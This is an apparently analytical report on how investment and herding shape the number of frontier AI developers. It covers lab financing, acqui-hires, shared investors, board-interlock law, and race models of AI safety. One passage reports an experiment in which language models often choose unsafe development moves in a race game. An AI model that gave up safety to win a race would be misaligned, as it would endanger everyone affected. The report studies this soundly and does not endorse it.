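Reflection's computing lease shows how exposed a smaller lab can be. According to FutureSearch, Reflection rents computing from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. All the money Reflection has raised would cover about 31 months of rent, with nothing left for other expenses. SpaceX also owns xAI, one of the companies Reflection hopes to catch.

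Two labs have secured much more computing. Safe Superintelligence expects Nvidia's investment to raise its computing tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Thinking Machines' deal with Nvidia covers at least a gigawatt of computing, measured by the electricity the machines use, with delivery beginning in early 2027. OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten gigawatts.

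Mirendil's result is the main evidence on the other side. One researcher working with AI agents trained a model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million, including failed experiments and data. If more labs can do this, F could fall sharply. But the published case for the model is based on coding, and Mirendil's research platform runs on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as well as its own. The result is therefore better evidence that a small lab can follow the leading labs cheaply than that it can lead.

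Some labs have narrowed their goals or had narrow ones from the start. Thinking Machines designed Inkling for companies to adapt to their own work and admitted that it wasn't the best model available, according to Constantin (2026) in *Thinking Machines Inkling*. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with less data and computing, and plans to sell the technology that makes this possible. Dina (2026) explains in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that Noeri adjusts a customer's instructions, tools and choice of models, and can work with other companies' models. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to rely mostly on other developers' models as well.

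These may be good businesses, and S&P Global found that several of the 2024 start-ups changed strategy once they saw that they couldn't keep up with the leaders. But these companies don't count as frontier developers. An investor who buys shares in Noeri may be copying a bet on AI, but the investment won't add to the number of frontier developers even if Noeri succeeds.

### Absorption by larger companies

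Larger companies have also hired away the people who made a lab worth funding. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of Inflection's founders, along with most of the staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before. Earlier that month Inflection had released a model it described as close to GPT-4, so it was a better candidate for the frontier than any lab in the table is now.

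Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, which was building AI agents to operate office software. Amazon hired the chief executive, David Luan, and much of the team, and licensed the technology. In August, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Shazeer then became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. All three start-ups kept operating without the people who had built their models.

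The business press calls such a deal an "acqui-hire". The buyer gets the team without buying the company, which can help it avoid a merger review. But Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024.

These deals reduce the number of independent developers, but they may encourage investors to fund more new labs. An investor who expects Microsoft or Google to pay for the team if the research fails has less to lose. Radical regards absorption, or a sale to a company in a specialised field, as the ordinary outcome for a new lab. It also warned that some deals leave little for the investors, and that the list of likely buyers is short and shrinking because most big technology companies have already chosen partners. A buyer that might pay $650 million for a team won't cover the losses of investors who bought in at a valuation of $6 billion.

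A large company can also hire a lab's staff one at a time without paying the lab. Meta has recruited from Thinking Machines this way, and Radical has seen the leading companies offer researchers ten times their current pay.

### What new labs change without reaching the frontier

Even a lab that never builds a frontier model takes researchers from companies that do. If FutureSearch's median forecasts are right, the six labs it covers will employ a total of about 44 former senior staff of the three leading developers by August 2027. That is few compared with those companies' total staff, but it could matter if a few people supply most of the ideas. Discovery Loop has a team of 43, three of whom have won the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award for early- and mid-career computer scientists.

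Google DeepMind has supplied more founders of new labs than its main rivals combined, and Google is one of only three developers that clearly meet the six-month rule. If departures slowed Google much more than OpenAI or Anthropic, investors who funded 40 new labs could end up reducing the number of frontier developers. There is no good evidence that this has happened. Google has kept releasing competitive models, and it has invested in several of the new labs, which maintains some connection with the people who left.

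Competition for researchers also raises every developer's costs. An established developer can match a tenfold pay offer more easily than a lab with $1 billion can, so the increase in F hurts newcomers most. Disk drive makers faced much the same problem in the 1980s, when dozens of start-ups competed for the same engineers.

New labs can also spread methods. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) accompanied the release of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others could adapt it without paying to train it. Reflection also publishes its weights. This lowers the cost of following the leaders, but probably not by much, because Chinese developers already give away stronger models. Founders' knowledge may matter more, because those who have worked at a leading lab know which expensive experiments failed, and their new labs can skip them.

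Other effects of the new labs favour the leaders. Mirendil pays to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and any lab that builds on those models adds to the leaders' revenue. Dean says Discovery Loop has already run more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement on its own systems. The lab says it is at least ten times as productive per person as other organisations its staff have seen. If that is right, the leaders can adopt the same methods and apply them with far more computing power.

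## Investors who own shares in rival developers

Google and Nvidia own shares in several of the new AI labs as well as in OpenAI and Anthropic. By late 2026, dozens of investors owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If these investors bought into both because others had, herding may affect how hard developers compete as well as how many there are.

### The old rule and how it broke

Venture firms used to back only one company in each new field, because they regarded a stake in a direct competitor as a conflict of interest. The rule made sense when a firm took a large stake, sat on the board and gave advice, since a partner who knew one company's plans could hardly advise its rival without using them. The rule was never absolute, and Axios' *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (2026) cites the maxim "No conflict, no interest", attributed to the venture capitalist John Doerr,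 who used it to stress how much start-up investments overlap.

Sound Ventures, the investment firm of the talent manager Guy Oseary, was one of the first firms to own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it already held OpenAI shares when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Oseary's house around 2023. Sound asked permission to invest in Anthropic, and did so only after both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed. In 2024 Sequoia Capital joined xAI's $6 billion round, although it owned OpenAI shares that it had bought from other holders at a valuation of $20 billion. The Information compared investing in rivals this way to buying an index fund.

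OpenAI then tried to bring the rule back for its own investors. During its $6.6 billion round in 2024, it asked them not to back Anthropic, xAI, the search company Perplexity or Safe Superintelligence. The Information reported that the request was not contractual and carried no penalty, and one large investor in the round said that OpenAI's objection alone would not stop it from backing a rival.

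Altman later gave a narrower account under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He denied that OpenAI had generally barred its investors from backing competitors, but said it had told those with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose this access if they made a non-passive investment in a competitor. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have made an informal request to all its investors and set a firmer condition for those who saw its plans. The condition protects secrets, but the request would also have kept money away from four named rivals.

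Some venture firms have begun to back both OpenAI and Anthropic. Roelof Botha, who ran Sequoia until November 2025, had avoided Anthropic and warned against concentrating venture money in a few highly valued start-ups, according to The Decoder. Two months after he lost the post, Sequoia was preparing a large investment in Anthropic, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) lists it among the participants in the February round. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reports that Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was also preparing to join. Coatue was one of the two lead investors in Anthropic's February round and a lead investor in OpenAI's autumn round, so it helped set the price of both companies within a year.

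### How many investors own both

In June 2026 WIRED used PitchBook data to count roughly 90 venture firms and other money managers that had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV reported that they made up almost 42 percent of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's. By September PitchBook's tally was at least 95, out of about 230 OpenAI investors and 300 Anthropic investors, so the proportions had hardly changed.

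These counts include some investors who bought their shares on the secondary market and may never have met the developer's managers or seen its plans. The old objection to backing rivals applies much less to them. The published totals don't separate these buyers from direct funders, so fewer than 95 firms directly funded both companies, but nobody outside PitchBook can easily tell how many. The tally also counts each investor once, whether it has a small second-hand holding or, like Coatue, has invested billions.

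It is also unclear whether an overlap of 95 investors is large. Suppose 1,000 investors were willing and able to buy shares in either company, and each company's investors were drawn at random from that pool. The expected overlap would be 69 (1,000 × 0.30 × 0.23). With a pool of about 730 it would be 95, the number PitchBook found, and with a pool of 5,000 it would be 14. Nobody knows the size of the pool, so the count, like the stock market measure of herding, can't be used to distinguish copying from independent choices.

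### Copying, spreading risk and the fear of missing out

An investor might own both companies to reduce risk. Suppose a fund has $100 million to invest, and each company has a 50 percent chance of tripling in value and is otherwise worth nothing. If the fund puts everything into one company, it ends up with $150 million on average but loses everything half the time. Splitting the money evenly gives the same average. If the companies' outcomes are independent, the chance of losing everything falls to 25 percent, and if exactly one of them must succeed, the fund gets $150 million for certain. If both depend entirely on whether AI pays off, splitting the money doesn't reduce the risk. Owning both reduces risk most when only one of the companies can succeed, which is also when the traditional conflict of interest from backing rivals is worst.

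A venture firm's clients could spread their risk across rival developers themselves, though. A pension fund can put money into one firm that owns OpenAI shares and another that owns Anthropic shares. A venture firm's partners have more reason to want both in the same fund, because their income depends on how that fund does. Spreading risk is a better explanation for a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's own money.

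The fear Karan Mehandru described, of having missed both companies, explains why a fund wants its first stake but not why it wants a second. Sequoia and Altimeter already owned OpenAI shares when they turned to Anthropic, so they may instead have feared missing whichever company did better. That fear leads to reputational herding, in which a fund owns whatever other funds own so that it can't fall far behind them.

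Three kinds of record would help to separate these motives:

- Whose money it is. Rich families who invest their own money have no clients to face. If venture firms hold both companies more often than families who had the same chance to buy, career worries are a likely reason.
- The size of the second stake. A fund that wants to reduce risk should split its money fairly evenly, whereas a token holding is enough for a fund that wants to tell clients it owns both.
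- The dates. As within a single funding round, purchases that cluster after a respected firm's would point to copying.

The last test would be difficult to run on Sequoia's move, since Anthropic's sales were growing so fast that there was news every month. Sequoia reversed its position soon after replacing Botha, who had held it, which suggests that the change of leadership mattered. But Anthropic was also a much bigger business in January than when Botha had first stayed away.

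Investors may also have copied the practice of backing rivals rather than any particular investment. The first firm to do it risked its reputation with founders, who might stop sharing their plans with it. Once dozens of firms had done it, another firm risked very little. The rule against backing rivals could therefore have collapsed quickly, even if every firm had its own sound reasons for investing in competing developers.

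The end of the rule has probably helped the company in second place. Under the old rule, each of the 95 investors would have had to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and those already committed to OpenAI could not have funded Anthropic's growth. Smaller developers may have lost out, because late investors who were shut out of the leaders once had to look for a third or fourth company, but can now buy shares in both leaders.

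### Why a shared owner might want less competition

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model early would earn OpenAI an extra $3 billion and cost Anthropic $4 billion in lost sales. An investor who owns only 1 percent of OpenAI gains $30 million and favours the release. An investor with 1 percent of each company loses $10 million and would rather OpenAI waited. An investor with 2 percent of OpenAI and 1 percent of Anthropic gains $20 million and favours the release. If OpenAI took the customers from Google instead, all three investors would favour it. Shared investors therefore have reason to oppose only some kinds of competition, and only if their stakes in the two rivals are of similar size.

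An investor who owns shares in two developers also pays twice when both do the same research. An investor who knew about one developer's failed experiments could save the other the expense of repeating them, but only by passing on the first developer's secrets.

A venture firm with stakes in two rival developers might want them to duplicate less research, but a chipmaker with the same stakes has the opposite interest. Nvidia, which has probably invested in more AI developers than any other company, sells more chips when two developers run the same experiment.

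### Evidence from drug start-ups and other companies

The closest study of shared venture investors, *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023), covers drug start-ups. It found that when start-ups shared an investor, the investor tended to hold back projects at the lagging start-up, withhold funding from it and redirect its research. Knowledge at Wharton describes the sample as 1,045 projects in Phase I, the first stage of testing in humans, run by 481 American start-ups between 2015 and 2018 and financed by 764 venture firms.

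The researchers looked at what a start-up did after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. Such progress might discourage any company, so they compared start-ups that shared an investor with the successful competitor to those that did not. According to an earlier version of the paper, 39 percent of the start-ups shared a venture investor with a close competitor. The start-ups that did were less likely to advance their own project after the competitor's success, and less likely to raise venture money. In that version, the effect appeared only under certain conditions, such as when the market had few competitors and when investors had larger stakes.

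Taylor and colleagues found evidence that investors had two motives. The effects were stronger where research cost more, which suggests that investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. They were also stronger where the technologies were more alike and there was less competition to begin with, which suggests that investors wanted the surviving project to have market power. The researchers concluded that shared ownership both benefits society, by making innovation more efficient, and harms it.

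Frontier AI resembles the markets where the strongest effects of shared ownership have been found, because research is very expensive and the few leading companies use similar methods. But a venture firm with a large stake in a small drug company can stop its research by refusing further funding, and no single investor can do that to OpenAI or Anthropic, which each have hundreds. The result applies better to the new AI labs. An investor in Anthropic that also backs a lab far behind it may prefer that lab to work on something different. Several of the new labs have narrowed their goals, though the cost of computing would explain that just as well.

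Across venture capital as a whole, sharing an investor seems to help start-ups. Lu (2022), in *Essays on Venture Capital Financing and Entrepreneurship*, compared matched start-ups after another company in their industry had raised money. Those that shared an investor with that company had a 1.31 percent higher probability of raising money within 180 days, and 3.37 percent higher within two years. The effect varied between industries. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because companies in the same industry may not compete for the same customers, whereas the drug start-ups were racing to make closely related products. A successful round may also make an investor more optimistic about the whole industry, including the other companies it already owns shares in.

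*Interlocking directorates, competition, and innovation* (Poberejsky, 2023) studied directors who sit on the boards of two rival listed American companies. These directors dampened competition but reduced redundant research, and the companies produced 17 percent more innovation, measured by patents, and its quality was 30 percent higher. The drug study found the same mixture of harm and benefit, though directors can influence a company far more directly than shareholders can.

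None of these studies covers frontier AI, where shared ownership has not visibly reduced competition between the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report that BNN Bloomberg carried in June, suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without their intense rivalry. By then the two companies already had about 90 investors in common. They might have competed even harder without those shared investors, though probably not much harder.

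### Board seats and the law

An investor needs some leverage to make a developer slow down or speed up, and few of the shared investors have a large stake or a board seat. Coatue was to invest about $1.5 billion in Anthropic's February round, or 0.4 percent of the company at a valuation of $380 billion. Large early backers own more, but Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026), a newsletter summary of the same New York Times article that the Inquirer carried, puts the stakes of Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq at as little as 1 percent each. Spark Capital, which has a seat on Anthropic's board, is now the exception.

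American law also limits what a shared investor can do with a board seat. Section 8 of the Clayton Act (1914) bars the same person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025), in *Anticompetitive Directors*, explain that the government doesn't have to prove harm to competition. The ban covers companies with more than $51.4 million in assets, and exempts rivals whose competing sales are very small. Owning shares in two competitors is not illegal in itself.

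The law is less settled when a venture firm puts different partners on the boards of two rivals. The 1914 act refers to corporations as well as people, so a court could treat the firm itself as the director of both companies. A 2003 decision allowed such a claim against an investment firm, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both support the theory, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question. In a database of 75,028 companies, Miles and colleagues found 4,632 cases of two people from one investor sitting on rival boards, more than twice the 1,777 cases of one person sitting on both, which is plainly illegal.

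In *Andreessen Horowitz focus of DOJ probe over board directors*, Sisco and Mascarenhas (2026) reported that the Justice Department is investigating the venture firm for having one partner on the board of Databricks and another on the board of Fivetran, a rival data company. Such cases usually end when a director resigns, and this one may end with no action. Miles and colleagues think resignations deter nobody, since companies keep whatever they gained before the authorities noticed.

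Mark Lemley told Fortune that shared directors are dangerous because they may discourage one company from doing anything that hurts the other, or encourage the two to merge. He was commenting on DoorDash's $17 billion agreement to buy Instacart, a rival delivery company. Garfinkle (2026), in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*, reported that a Sequoia partner sat on each board. If a shared investor helped arrange a merger between two frontier developers, the number of developers would fall by one.

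The Clayton Act's ban on one person serving on the boards of two competitors applies to companies that compete for revenue now, so a new AI lab with nothing to sell probably falls outside it, even if the lab intends to overtake OpenAI. Miles and colleagues suggest extending the ban to companies that could realistically become competitors. Musk's lawsuit alleges that two people broke the existing ban by serving on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Bloomberg Law's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) notes that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department filed a statement in the case.

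### Control without shareholders

Even without such laws, investors would have little formal control over Anthropic. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company, elects most of Anthropic's directors. On nearly all other questions, the seven co-founders together have 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, so they could outvote all other shareholders combined on, for example, the pace of releases. They lose that majority if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

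The big technology companies don't control the developers either. Siegler thinks they have kept their stakes below a controlling size only because anything larger would alarm regulators. Their influence comes from the money and computing they provide. Amazon, for example, attached conditions to most of its promised investment in OpenAI. A supplier of computing can also affect how fast a developer trains its next model, even without a vote.

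Shareholders without votes can still create pressure to grow, because the price they paid was based on expected growth. An investor who bought Anthropic shares at the November offering price and hopes to earn 10 percent a year needs the company's value to rise from $1.5 trillion to about $2.4 trillion in five years. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and its sales suffered, the founders could ignore shareholders' complaints because they hold a majority of the votes. But the share price would fall, new shares would raise less money, and employees who own shares would be poorer. Anthropic's computing commitments also far exceed its cash, so even if the founders chose to slow down, the company would need either rising sales or investors willing to buy more shares.

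Early investors may have less reason than later ones to press a developer to move fast. The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms stood to make at least ten times their money after Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading. A fund with a gain that large would still do well if growth slowed, unlike someone who bought on the first day.

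A shared investor might also mind a delay less than other shareholders do. If Anthropic waited and OpenAI took its customers, an owner of both would recover part of the loss. The number of shared investors will grow if OpenAI lists its shares too. Index funds, which buy most of the companies on the stock market, would then hold both developers on behalf of ordinary savers. These funds rarely try to influence how a company is run, and economists still disagree about whether such passive ownership weakens competition.

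## How the number of developers affects racing and safety

Shared investors seem to have done little to slow the race between the leading developers. The number of developers may matter more. Researchers have studied its effect mainly with race models, in which each developer chooses how much safety to give up to win. In most of these models, extra developers increase the danger. The size of the increase depends partly on where the extra developers get their money and computing, which investors influence.

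### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest of these models. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

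A team gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included, and that n teams have all chosen the same s. One team considers cutting its safety by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. The cost is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the cost balance when

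s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it suffers less often from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. If e and μ are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

The results change when teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 0.5. A large μ means skill matters much more than taking risks.

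| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make the race safer only when skill matters a lot and each team knows just its own capability. In that case weak teams take safety risks and strong teams don't, and the winner is more likely to be strong in a field of five than in a smaller one. When every team's capability is public, the leader only has to go fast enough to beat the runner-up, but with more teams the runner-up tends to be closer, so the leader has to go faster.

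Frontier AI is probably closest to the public case, because anyone can test the released models, although companies also have unreleased ones. If so, and if more funding makes a company more capable, investors herding behind one company would reduce the danger by leaving fewer teams and giving the leader a bigger lead, while investors herding into the whole field would increase it. But nobody has measured μ or e, and each team in this model makes a single choice and can't respond to the others.

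### Labs that share the danger but not the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a more detailed model in which labs choose how fast to go. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that goes faster reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge, which in the main calibration makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

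Racing labs move faster than is best for them as a group, for two reasons. First, if one of three labs delays by a month, it removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would remove, yet it bears the full burden of waiting. Second, it falls behind in the contest for a commercial prize, whereas a joint delay would leave each lab's chances unchanged.

Gan calculated how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. This hurdle is

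Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where

- N is the number of labs;
- r is the monthly discount rate, the value a lab loses by getting its payoff a month later (0.25 percent);
- κ is the sensitivity of the contest, which measures how much an early arrival helps (0.075, so that a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5);
- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, the rest being value that each lab keeps whoever wins (0.5 with three labs).

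Let V be the danger added if all N labs arrive a month sooner. One lab that speeds up alone adds V/N. It gains r from the earlier payoff and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of the prize, since it takes chances away from N − 1 rivals. It stops speeding up when V/N equals r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so the hurdle for V is rN + κ(N − 1)π. Under a rule that binds every lab, nobody's odds change, so the hurdle is only r.

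With three labs, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The table shows results for other numbers of labs, where "Research" is the share of computing each lab spends on capability.

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
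| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A fifth lab changes nothing, because four labs already spend as much on research as the model allows.

These percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on research. The 53 and 81 percent follow from the assumed 75 percent and several other assumptions. When Gan started from 25 percent, racing added 21 points of risk compared with a common rule, instead of 69. With a starting figure below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three labs spend half their computing on research.

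The effect of extra labs on speed also depends on how danger is assumed to change with the number of labs. In the main version, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so a fourth lab makes each of the others less dangerous. When Gan instead fixed the danger per lab, the hurdle was 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so beyond three labs each one slows down a little. The total risk still rose with every lab added, from one to five, because there were more labs that could cause a catastrophe. Gan calculated this for these particular values and didn't prove that it always holds.

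Investors can affect κ as well as N. If they all back whichever company is ahead, a lab that falls behind loses its funding as well as its customers, which makes arriving early more valuable. Gan found that with three labs, halving κ lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 percent. If herding drives one of three labs out of business and also doubles κ, the hurdle for the remaining two is 0.5 + 15 × 0.6 = 9.5 percent (π is 0.6 with two labs). This is higher than it was for three, so herding can leave fewer developers that race harder.

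### Whether investors split a pool or enlarge it

In Gan's model, each additional lab brings its own computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model companies that divide a fixed pool of resources as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company splits its share between speed and safety. As the number of companies in this model rises, the industry moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

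In the model, each company expects to gain from AGI if the number of companies is below a critical level, but above that level companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so because a company that stays out of the race will still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win, Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works.

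Extra resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. When the number of companies is below the critical number, extra resources also make AGI safer, because companies spend some of them on safety, but above that number they make AGI more dangerous. The policy school's article concludes that governments might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

Which of the two models fits better depends on what the herd does with its money. If it moves money from the leaders to newcomers while the total, K in the formula N = K / F, stays the same, there would be more developers with less money each, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result would apply. If the herd brings new money to newcomers and the leaders keep theirs, Gan's model fits better. If the herd only makes the leaders' rounds bigger, development speeds up, and the effect on safety depends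 on whether the industry is above or below the critical number, which is unknown for frontier AI.

Between 2023 and 2026 investors clearly enlarged the pool of money. They may not have enlarged the supply of chips and experienced researchers by as much, because chip factories take years to build and researchers take years to train. If 40 new labs raise $40 billion and spend it outbidding one another for the same chips and people, they are still dividing a fixed pool of both. The fixed-pool model may therefore describe the first years of a funding boom, and Gan's model the years after supply has caught up.

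An extra developer doesn't always make the race worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a public project that put safety ahead of speed could help, partly because private companies would respond by being more careful. A private lab whose backers cared mainly about safety might have the same effect, but only if it kept its priorities once it needed billions from other investors. Several of Anthropic's early backers cared about safety, and the company is now among the race's leaders.

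### Companies that watch each other

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh have studied this problem using two models where a pair of firms can see and respond to each other's moves.

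In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), each of two firms can change its speed at any time, anywhere from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Once either firm's does, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

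In an invented example, two firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race and by 10 percent if both keep pace with safety. Racing is better for the pair unless the risk of disaster is more than about 10 percent a year. Each firm must also resist the temptation to get ahead while the other holds back.

When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, they restrain themselves without any agreement or law. When it is intermediate, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is more likely if safety research moves faster and if the firms care more about the future. It is less likely if a firm can hide a new model for some time before releasing it, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

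"Low" here refers only to the firms' own profits. In the example, two firms would accept an 8 percent risk of disaster every year because the model leaves out the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh noted that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about those losses.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm can't start again once it has stopped, and that developing the technology is dangerous but using it isn't. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that reaches that point knows its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop as well. If each firm learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, however, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

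Trust matters in a similar way. Each firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Two sensible firms race to disaster when trust is low, but very rarely do when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can do harm at first, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

Both models have only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh argued that, with perfect visibility, their conclusion about when firms stop extends to any number, because each firm that stops knows that the remaining ones will see it. Trust is probably harder to maintain with more firms. The real number of frontier developers is between three and about seven. If each rival has an independent 5 percent chance of being the type that never stops, the chance that a developer faces at least one such rival is 10 percent with three developers and 26 percent with seven.

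*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter a race to deploy AGI and can widen the gap between what competitors do and what would be best for society. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model firms hold back when the risk is high. The disagreement probably comes from what a firm can achieve by waiting. A firm can avoid the catastrophe by holding back only if its restraint leads its rival to hold back too, so the danger gives it little reason to wait if it expects the rival to go ahead anyway.

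### Race games with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested these ideas by having pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a game. A safe move took a player one step forward, and an unsafe one took her one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, but could then lose everything. That chance rose with the share of unsafe moves she had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

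Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their moves. In later analyses, the most reliable influence was the rival's last move. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so.

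The evidence that falling behind leads players to make unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose the safe move, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe one. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, more likely to repeat it when they were ahead.

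The game also differs from the race models in that no player could ruin the other. Only the winner risked losing anything, and only through her own unsafe moves. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what effect a third would have.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and added versions with more players. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, people chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, through 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In 180 races with three to five players, models didn't consistently play less safely in larger groups.

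Position in the race mattered for some models but not others. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, while GPT-5.4-nano did so about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

These results are poor evidence about companies, and the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. In some versions, its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. The stronger models may have followed the game better, but the researchers didn't give them the same tests.

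### The case for more developers

Race models include only one kind of harm, a disaster that hurts everybody. A world with very few developers has other dangers. A single company with the most capable AI could decide who may use it, at what price and for what purposes, and a government that depended on that company would have little to bargain with. Armstrong and colleagues' model includes the teams' enmity towards one another, but not the interests of people outside the teams, who may care a great deal about who wins.

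The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), produced by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists "market concentration and single points of failure" among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Suppose, for example, that each developer has a 5 percent chance each year of a fault that puts its models out of use. With one developer, there is a 5 percent chance each year that everybody loses service. With three developers whose faults are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in 8,000, although the chance that at least one fails rises to 14 percent.

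Much of the disagreement over the safest number of developers is about how far a failure would spread. If a fault harms only the customers of the company that caused it, more developers make the world safer, because the other companies keep working. If a failure at any one company can harm everyone, as in Gan's model, each extra developer adds danger. Both kinds of failure are possible, so the best number depends on which is more likely and how much worse the second kind would be.

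Faults at different developers may not be independent, though, because the developers rent computing from the same few cloud companies and use many of the same Nvidia chips. Some new AI labs also build on the leaders' models, so a fault at OpenAI or Anthropic could stop them too.

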